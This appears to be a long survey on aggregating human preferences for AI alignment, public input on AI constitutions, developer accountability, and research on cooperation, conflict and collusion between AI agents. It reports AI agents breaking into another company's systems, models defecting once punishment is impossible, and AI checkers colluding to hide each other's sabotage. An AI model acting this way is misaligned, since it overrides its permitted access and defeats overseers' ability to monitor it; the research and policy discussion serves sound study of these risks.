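Ana and Cleo prefer cooking to cleaning. Ana and Ben prefer cleaning to gardening. But Ben and Cleo prefer gardening to cooking, so the majorities form a cycle. Whatever the robot does first, two of the three would rather it did something else. If they vote in stages, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. For example, if cooking faces cleaning first, cooking wins and then loses to gardening.

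In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, with no cycles. Suppose it also puts X above Y whenever everybody does, and orders X and Y based only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that one person must then be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Groups can still avoid the problem when their preferences follow a simple pattern. A family choosing a temperature for its thermostat will usually be fine, because if everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite, the middle person's favourite beats every other setting in a majority vote. But no rule works well for every kind of disagreement, so whoever picks the rule has to choose which flaw to accept.

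AI developers make this choice when they train chatbots on human feedback, whether or not they think of it as voting. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when raters disagree, this method ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, given unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for cases where raters differ in ways the developer can't see. Many developers first replace the raters' votes on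 each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This produces a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell her employer about an illness. Answer A advises telling, answer B advises waiting, and answer C is a clumsier version of B. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

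| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average (Borda) | Contests won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: tell** | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| **B: wait** | 40 | – | 100 | 70 | 1 |
| **C: wait, clumsily put** | 40 | 0 | – | 20 | 0 |

Borda ranks B first and Copeland ranks A first. Neither result is simply a mistake, since Borda favours answers that few people rank last and Copeland favours answers that most people prefer. But B wins under Borda only because C is one of the options. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many of them happen to be in the sample.

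*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 raters who favour A falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 and A wins. Further training can magnify small differences in score. In the standard formula, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*β* × gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores and the developer chooses *β* to set how strongly training favours higher scores. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35 if *β* is 1, and by about 20 if *β* is 10.

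*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should make such decisions deliberately, including the choice of whose feedback to collect.

### Asking the public

Members of the public can help write the rules an AI model follows. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

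Software sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one scores 0.70 and fails, despite 91 per cent support overall. A statement that 87 per cent of each group supports scores 0.76 and passes. To protect the smaller group, the rule can favour statements with less total support.

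Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and was about as good at mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, where people are most likely to disagree. They excluded a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution could not give a chatbot the means to report anything.

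For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to the company's written rules and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI changed some rules in response and declined to change others. It said public input was less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

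This is consultation, because the company still makes the decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Anthropic's constitution, argues that a thorough corporate document can make matters worse by appearing to settle questions that belong to legislatures and the public. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the decision to 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A developer could ignore all three, but would then lose access to federal contracts.

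### Machines that mediate and machines that represent

Voting on statements does little to help people change their minds or find a compromise. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine to help people do this. Members of a small group each write down their opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings and shows the group the top statements. Members rank them and criticise the winner, and the machine revises it. Its voting rule, unlike the Borda count, prevents near-identical statements from changing the result.

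The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

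Using the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Opinions did not converge in this way among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, but their views had a weight of about 36 per cent in the revised statements. The procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does, since opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

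Live discussion has given less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The discussions lasted only five minutes, and groups knew that agreeing would give them more influence over the payout, so there may have been little room for a facilitator to help. Even so, participants' satisfaction is a poor test of whether a mediator is neutral.

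A more radical idea is to have AI agents deliberate in people's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans, who helped to divide budgets between AI safety priorities in three ways. They rated joining a discussion with four AI agents at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent to speak for them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget at 6.1. The study's headline figure is that representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point ratings, the agents closed only about half the gap:

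(6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 53 per cent.

Nobody in the experiment deliberated with other humans, so it can't show whether agents are a good substitute for a real assembly.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, demanded specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the four other models, so a citizen's influence might depend on which AI she could afford. If everyone used an uncooperative agent that wrote long messages, the advantage would probably cancel out and the discussions would get worse, as when everyone overfishes a shared lake. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this.

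### Full-stack alignment

Better deliberation does little good if institutions then distort what people have said. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who wants meaningful connection with other people. A social media platform records this as engagement, its managers report daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. An AI system that perfectly served any of these targets could still leave that person scrolling alone. The paper proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

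Edelman and colleagues blame the distortion on incentives, on the difficulty of expressing collective goals, and on laws that take years to adapt. They think the usual ways of describing values make these problems worse. Data on choices can look the same for a person who enjoys scrolling and one who can't stop. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

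Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative, thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. One existing method interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what a person would pay attention to when choosing the chatbot's words, such as whether they are kind or supportive, whereas a simple survey might collect slogans from both sides. The interviewer leaves out anything the person wants only as a means to something else. The hope is that people who disagree about abortion can agree on much of what remains. Edelman and colleagues see uses for such models in personal assistants, negotiations between AI agents, markets and regulation that keeps pace with AI.

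They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value, and people will disagree about that too. The bigger difficulty is that many institutions already know what people want and have reasons to do something else. A platform with a perfect description of its users' need for friendship would still earn its money from advertisements. Better descriptions would help regulators and honest companies, but they would not have saved the construction company in Critch's story, which lost its customers because it refused to automate.

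### Holding developers to account

Accountability requires a way to find out what a company did, such as audits and incident reports, and a way to make it answer for the consequences, such as fines and liability (the legal duty to pay for harm).

An audit's credibility depends on who controls it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, welcome this but doubt that it would reassure a rival, because the companies would both hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds.

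California has a working scheme for incident reports under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill and dropped its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

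Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation. A year earlier, it had warned the governor about the cost of having different rules in different states.

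The law also has a gap that the amendment would not close. It defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A production web that gradually made people dependent on it might never cause a reportable incident, and every company in it could file truthful reports.

Liability is harder still when several companies contribute to one harm. Suppose a developer releases a model, a second company adapts it and a third deploys it, and together they cause $100 million of damage. If each pays a third, they may all take too little care. For example, if the developer could make the accident 10 percentage points less likely by spending $4 million on a precaution, this would reduce the expected damage by $10 million and so be worthwhile. But the developer's own expected liability would fall by only about $3.3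 million, so it is better off skipping the precaution.

Courts can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that was worth its cost. Under joint and several liability, they can make it pay the full damages and leave it to recover what it can from the other companies responsible. This restores the incentive to take precautions, though the company may object that it is paying for others' mistakes. Courts can sometimes assign liability without knowing who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug that had harmed her before birth, although she could not identify whose pills her mother had taken. The court divided the damages by market share. This worked because the companies' pills were interchangeable, whereas interacting AI systems may contribute to a harm in very different ways. Researchers could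 help by designing records that show which agent did what, and on whose instructions.

None of these remedies works directly against extinction, because no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Liability can still discourage smaller accidents that have the same causes. It can also make companies buy insurance, which gives insurers a reason to inspect them. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets.

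### Whether this could help prevent extinction

The best argument that research on collective decisions could reduce existential risk is about reaching agreement on limits. Landemore and Tang think that the race between AI developers resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch the stag only if everyone cooperates, and each is tempted to leave for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. On this view, developers would cooperate without being forced if they were assured that the others would too.

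Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. Suppose the companies in the lake example are developing AI, with the same profits as before, but if either one races, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. The profit of 5 from racing alone is then worth 2.5 on average, and the profit of 1 when both race is worth 0.5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
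|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Racing alone is now worth less than joint restraint, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Credible audits could raise *p*, and open deliberation might help the companies reach a shared view of the danger. But if they put the chance of disaster below 40 per cent, racing alone is worth more than 3 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. They would then need binding rules as well as assurance. Many people who run AI companies give estimates well below 40 per cent.

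Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. People may accept a burdensome limit more readily if they think the process was fair, and a limit that half the population resents may be repealed after the next election. An assembly would still need experts to tell it what was happening inside the companies, and it is unclear why the US or Chinese government would defer to it.

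Critics can fairly reply that deliberation is too slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a public consultation that produced a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, but took 20 years. AI could speed up part of this. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, and a full round takes about 15 minutes. But most of the delay comes from getting governments and companies to act on what people decide.

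The topics studied have also been fairly remote from the worst outcomes. In OpenAI's survey, the main disagreements were about political and sexual content and how to treat conspiracy theories. In New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 recommendations on how their local government should use AI. Anthis and colleagues came closer by having agents discuss AI safety budgets, but had to drop 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research. People who relied on such agents might have no representation on the most dangerous subjects. Who writes an AI system's constitution also matters little if the developer cannot make the system follow one reliably.

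Much of the remaining work belongs to lawyers, diplomats and legislators. Computer scientists can show that a voting rule is vulnerable to paraphrases, but they have no special authority to say how much protection a minority deserves. Their skills matter more for checking whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, whether a mediator is steering a group, and which of several systems caused a harm. None of the experiments tested whether competitors would keep to a limit they had accepted when doing so required a sacrifice. We would learn more about extinction risk from such an experiment than from another survey on how chatbots should talk.

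## Research on cooperation and conflict between AI systems

Competitors who accept a limit still have to trust one another to keep it. Two research agendas address how AI systems could earn that trust and what could happen if they don't. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) focuses on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) focuses on building the skills that help people and machines cooperate.

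### What the two agendas ask

Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He worries about war, extortion and long-running waste such as overfishing a lake. More powerful parties could do more damage, whether they are aligned AI systems or people relying on powerful but narrow AI tools.

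Among his political questions is which distributions of power carry the least risk. He doubts that the answer is simply a single dominant power, even though it would have nobody to fight. His technical questions include how an AI system can show that it will do what it says, which bargaining procedures are both peaceful and attractive to a selfish agent, and whether training agents together makes them cooperative or teaches them to punish unfairness at their own expense, as people do. He also asks when people believe a machine's promises, and how an agent should make a choice that is itself evidence of what a similar agent will choose.

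Dafoe and colleagues organise their agenda around four capabilities, and illustrate them with self-driving cars and pandemics.

| Capability | Self-driving cars | Countries preparing for a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Noticing that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen the car | Knowing one another well enough to agree on fair shares of the cost |
| **Communication** | Warning the cars behind about debris | Reporting an outbreak reliably |
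| **Commitment** | Promising to keep moving if another car makes room | Promising to share supplies even in a crisis |
| **Institutions** | Setting congestion charges | Building an organisation to coordinate the response |

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" calls for training environments in which cooperation is essential, difficult, learnable and measurable. It also calls for more research on mixed motives, where the parties share some interests but have reasons to deceive each other. It compares reputation, delegation, contracts and special hardware as means of commitment. Its section on institutions raises the question of whether a navigation app could give all drivers better routes while keeping it in each driver's interest to follow its advice.

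Their agenda is the broader of the two, since it includes tools that help people cooperate. Much of it has little to do with extinction. Research on how self-driving cars merge in traffic, for example, would reduce that risk only if the same methods worked for treaties. Clifton's agenda is more closely related to existential risk but harder to test, because the systems it concerns did not exist when he wrote it.

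### Why rational parties fight

War wastes what the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight. Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who considered three explanations: stakes that cannot be divided, private information, and promises that nobody can rely on.

An example from another political scientist, Robert Powell, shows why indivisible stakes are the weakest of the three. Suppose countries A and B both value a territory at 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is at least as good as war for both. If they can't divide the territory, they can run a war simulation that both trust and give the winner the whole territory. On average, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because they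 avoid the losses from fighting.

Private information can remove every such deal. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, while B, which doesn't know about the weapon, puts its own chance at 60 per cent. A expects 70 from war and B expects 40, which adds up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it. A could also say that it is strong, but B couldn't rely on this because a weak country could say the same.

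If each side's losses from war were 25 instead of 20, the two sides would expect 65 and 35 from fighting, and a peaceful division would be possible again. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved a general result of this kind, in which peace is possible only if the losses from war are large enough. More destructive weapons can therefore make a war both easier to avoid and worse if it happens.

A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to A. B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent now to 20 per cent next year. War is worth 40 to A now (0.6 × 100 − 20) but would be worth nothing next year (0.2 × 100 − 20), so B could then demand the whole territory. Both would prefer a permanent even split to a war now, and B would promise one. But nothing would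 force B to keep that promise next year, so A may attack now. A country about to develop much stronger AI than its rival could be in B's position.

AI might make promises and threats easier to believe, for instance if one system could inspect another's workings. But a machine's threats might be less convincing than a person's, since it has no equivalent of the visible anger that shows a person is serious.

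Being able to bind oneself is not always safer, either. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel will win, so each wants to do it first, and if both do it at once they crash. Clifton calls the similar rush to make threats a commitment race.

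Chicken has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, so they crash in one game out of 100 on average. Over 100 games, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Clifton suggests that each side could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. This works if both have the same split in mind, but can fail if they disagree about which split is fair.

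### Programs that read each other

The fishing companies could solve their commitment problem through program equilibrium, in which each submits a program that can read the other's code. But if a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a stray space in the other's code would prevent cooperation.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a more robust program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Suppose both fishing companies submit this program with ε set to 0.05. A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1 in 20 chance of ending it, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program holds back and each earlier program copies that choice, so both companies hold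 back and earn 3.

If A switches to a program that always fishes hard, B's program holds back only 5 per cent of the time. A then earns an average of

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

so switching doesn't pay.

Another program searches for a proof that its opponent will hold back, and fishes hard if it finds none below a set length. Two copies of this program both hold back, which follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He proved that if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs hold back" had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and hold back, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. The argument also works for searches of limited length, if the limit is high enough. Oesterheld showed that this program and the simulating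 one cooperate with each other, even though their code differs.

With the default reversed, a program holds back unless it can prove that its opponent will fish hard. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program both fish hard, even though its rule sounds friendlier. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) collected results like this and listed ten open problems in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that when the friendly-sounding program meets the suspicious one, the friendly one holds back and the suspicious one fishes hard. In the lake example, the friendly program would therefore earn 1 against its copy and nothing against the suspicious program.

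These results assume that each program can see the other's exact code, that this is the code that runs, and that the program can work out what the code will do. A language model does not easily meet any of these conditions. Its behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can prove in general how those numbers will make it act in a new situation. A rival could run a copy and watch it, but many developers keep the numbers secret, and the real agent may have private instructions or memories that the copy lacks. Clifton adds that if two robots choose by pressing buttons, each also needs to know that the other's program controls the arm that presses the button.

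Duclaux and colleagues point out that real agents often know only that they belong to the same family of models, so the researchers also study programs with partial information about each other. Even with full information, mutual overfishing remains an equilibrium, and where several deals are possible, the programs still need to agree on one.

### Making conflict less harmful

Parties that can make binding commitments may still disagree about what would happen without a deal, and therefore about which deals would improve on that outcome. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing the situation so that, whatever the parties would otherwise have done, nobody ends up worse off and at least one party can end up better off.

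Surrogate goals apply the idea to threats. Suppose Bob's AI agent runs his business, and Alice might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the market. Before she does, Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

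Clifton's agenda gives payoffs for a threat of this kind.

| | Alice threatens Bob's business | Alice threatens the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's agent gives in** | Bob −5, Alice 5 | Bob −5, Alice 5 |
| **Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat** | Bob −10, Alice −2 | Bob 0, Alice −1.9 |

If the agent gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time, the surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from 6.5 to 3.5. Alice's average gain rises from 2.9 to 2.93 because she loses slightly less when she carries out the new threat, so she has a reason to switch to it.

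The main difficulty is convincing Alice that the agent will respond to burned money as it would to the advertisements, when she knows that Bob himself doesn't care about burned money. If she thinks the agent will give in only half the time, the surrogate threat is worth 1.55 to her and she will go back to the advertisements.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build agents that respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training made the responses to both threats similar. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. Each step took place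 in a separate conversation, so that the model responded without information that the original threat was harmless.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects when money was about to burn for some other reason. The study provides little evidence about credibility, because it measured how the target responded, not whether a threatener would believe the target would respond that way. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

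Safe Pareto improvements can also make other kinds of conflict less damaging. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken with different payoffs, in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this without being paid.

| | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
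|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Only the first player dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second player dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5, and no ordinary deal can satisfy both because there is at most 8 to share. Instead, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the papers determine what they do. If only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second player concedes and receives a payment of 3. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, which halves the differences between payoffs without changing which choices are better. Each player should therefore write down whatever they would have done without the agreement.

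The method assumes that people and machines would choose in the same way under the new rules, and that they can make binding agreements and payments. It can also leave some of the danger in place. If both write "dare" in this example, they still crash 5 times out of 12, a risk that would be too high if the crash were a nuclear war.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) build a similar safeguard into programs. When the programs' usual choices would produce a wasteful result, the programs switch to one that is better for both.

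### How language models behave in social dilemmas

Researchers test language models with games called social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced an early example, GovSim, in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units, the remaining stock doubles after each round's catch, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can fish forever if they take 10 units each, but if they take 12 each, the lake is empty by the third round.

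Most models in the 2024 study failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between agents made an important difference. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own enforceable rules. When fish were abundant, this raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone.

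*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to support cooperation, using six models in four social dilemmas. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent, the payoff when all players defect, to 100 per cent, the payoff when all players cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

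| Arrangement | All six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **A single game with no support** | 7% | 2% |
| **New partners, with a full record of past behaviour** | 23% | – |
| **New partners, with a simpler record** | 32% | – |
| **Repeated games with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts with payments** | 80% | 100% |

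The newer models nearly always defected in the single game, as their instructions implied. With the same selfish instructions, the agents cooperated much more once they could sign contracts. Competition then helped too, because models that used the arrangements well earned more. However, the experiment enforced every contract automatically, whereas companies or states would have to arrange enforcement themselves.

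Models also differ in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including many repeated ones. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was the best predictor of how much it cooperated. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats the company's business partners.

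In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, when other players could no longer punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Catastrophic choices resemble the tenth round because nobody can punish them afterwards.

High cooperation rates can also hide a lack of judgement. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a known risk that everyone would lose what they had kept. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 units at a 10 per cent risk and 20 at a 50 per cent risk, so contributing benefits the group only when the risk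 is above 50 per cent.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when there was no risk. Several could identify the choice with the higher payoff but kept contributing the same amount. This apparent generosity left groups fragile. In groups that mixed different models and aimed for exactly 120, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused everyone to fail. Tests in which a model plays only with copies of itself would miss this problem.

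In other experiments, more memory or reasoning did not reliably increase cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it was shown one past round and 25 per cent when it was shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B stayed at almost 100 per cent throughout. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment, SanctSim, in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish cheats and contributed less to the common good than other models did.

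### When cooperation is the danger

These skills could also help AI systems work together against people. Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep agents independent. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work for sabotage. If both do better by keeping quiet, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the company wants them to report each other.

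Duclaux and colleagues studied eight simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs generally cooperated more as they learned more about each other, with some exceptions when they had little information. The researchers conclude that what AI systems can know about one another matters for any safety method that relies on one system to check another. If rivals open up their systems in the hope of making peace, that openness could also help the systems collude.

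Commitment can also be used to help or to harm. In the example with Bob, Alice loses 2 by carrying out her threat, so she has no reason to do it once Bob's agent has refused. If she can bind herself in advance, the agent gives in, because it loses 5 by doing so and 10 by refusing. Clifton says that research on commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce.

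A common view is that researchers should aim for differential progress, which means advancing skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion or collusion. A tool can meet this standard even if it has some harmful uses. Surrogate goals meet it well because they can greatly reduce the harm to the target of a threat while giving the threatener almost no extra benefit. Better methods for predicting when an opponent will give in fit the standard poorly, because they help an extortionist as much as an honest negotiator.

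The test is harder to apply to general abilities such as making binding promises. One approach is to provide those abilities through institutions that can refuse to serve some users. A court will enforce a contract to deliver fish but not an agreement between rivals to fix the price. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let people commit to a threat by asking to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. Contracts produced the most cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, and a contract service for AI agents could have rules similar to a court's. Agents that can read each other's code would not need such a service to make binding agreements, so nobody could refuse to enforce them.

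Differential progress is still mostly a principle for choosing projects, because it is hard to measure how much an advance helps each side. Tewolde and colleagues count mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a success, while Duclaux and colleagues treat it as collusion. The two cases differ in whether the players' cooperation harms someone outside the game, and neither experiment includes such a person. A better test would offer the same models some deals that benefit everyone and others that benefit only the models and harm an outsider. Researchers could then look for training methods that make models accept more of the good deals without accepting more of the bad ones.

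## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, covers AI agents that fail to cooperate when they should or cooperate when they shouldn't. Lewis Hammond led the work, and his 43 co-authors include Clifton, Kulveit and Oesterheld. The report excludes dangers that a single AI system would pose in much the same way, so it doesn't cover alignment itself.

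### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and his co-authors sort failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether we want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include wars and overfished lakes. In collusion, agents cooperate when we don't want them to.

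The seven risk factors are conditions that make these failures more likely, and one factor can contribute to several failures.

| | Example of how it does harm | One proposed line of research |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | Two self-driving cars trained in different countries block an ambulance | Shared conventions and ways to communicate |
| **Conflict** | AI assistants reserve every table in town and cancel most of them later | Ways for agents to reward each other for cooperating |
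| **Collusion** | Competing shops' pricing programs keep prices high | General methods for detecting collusion |
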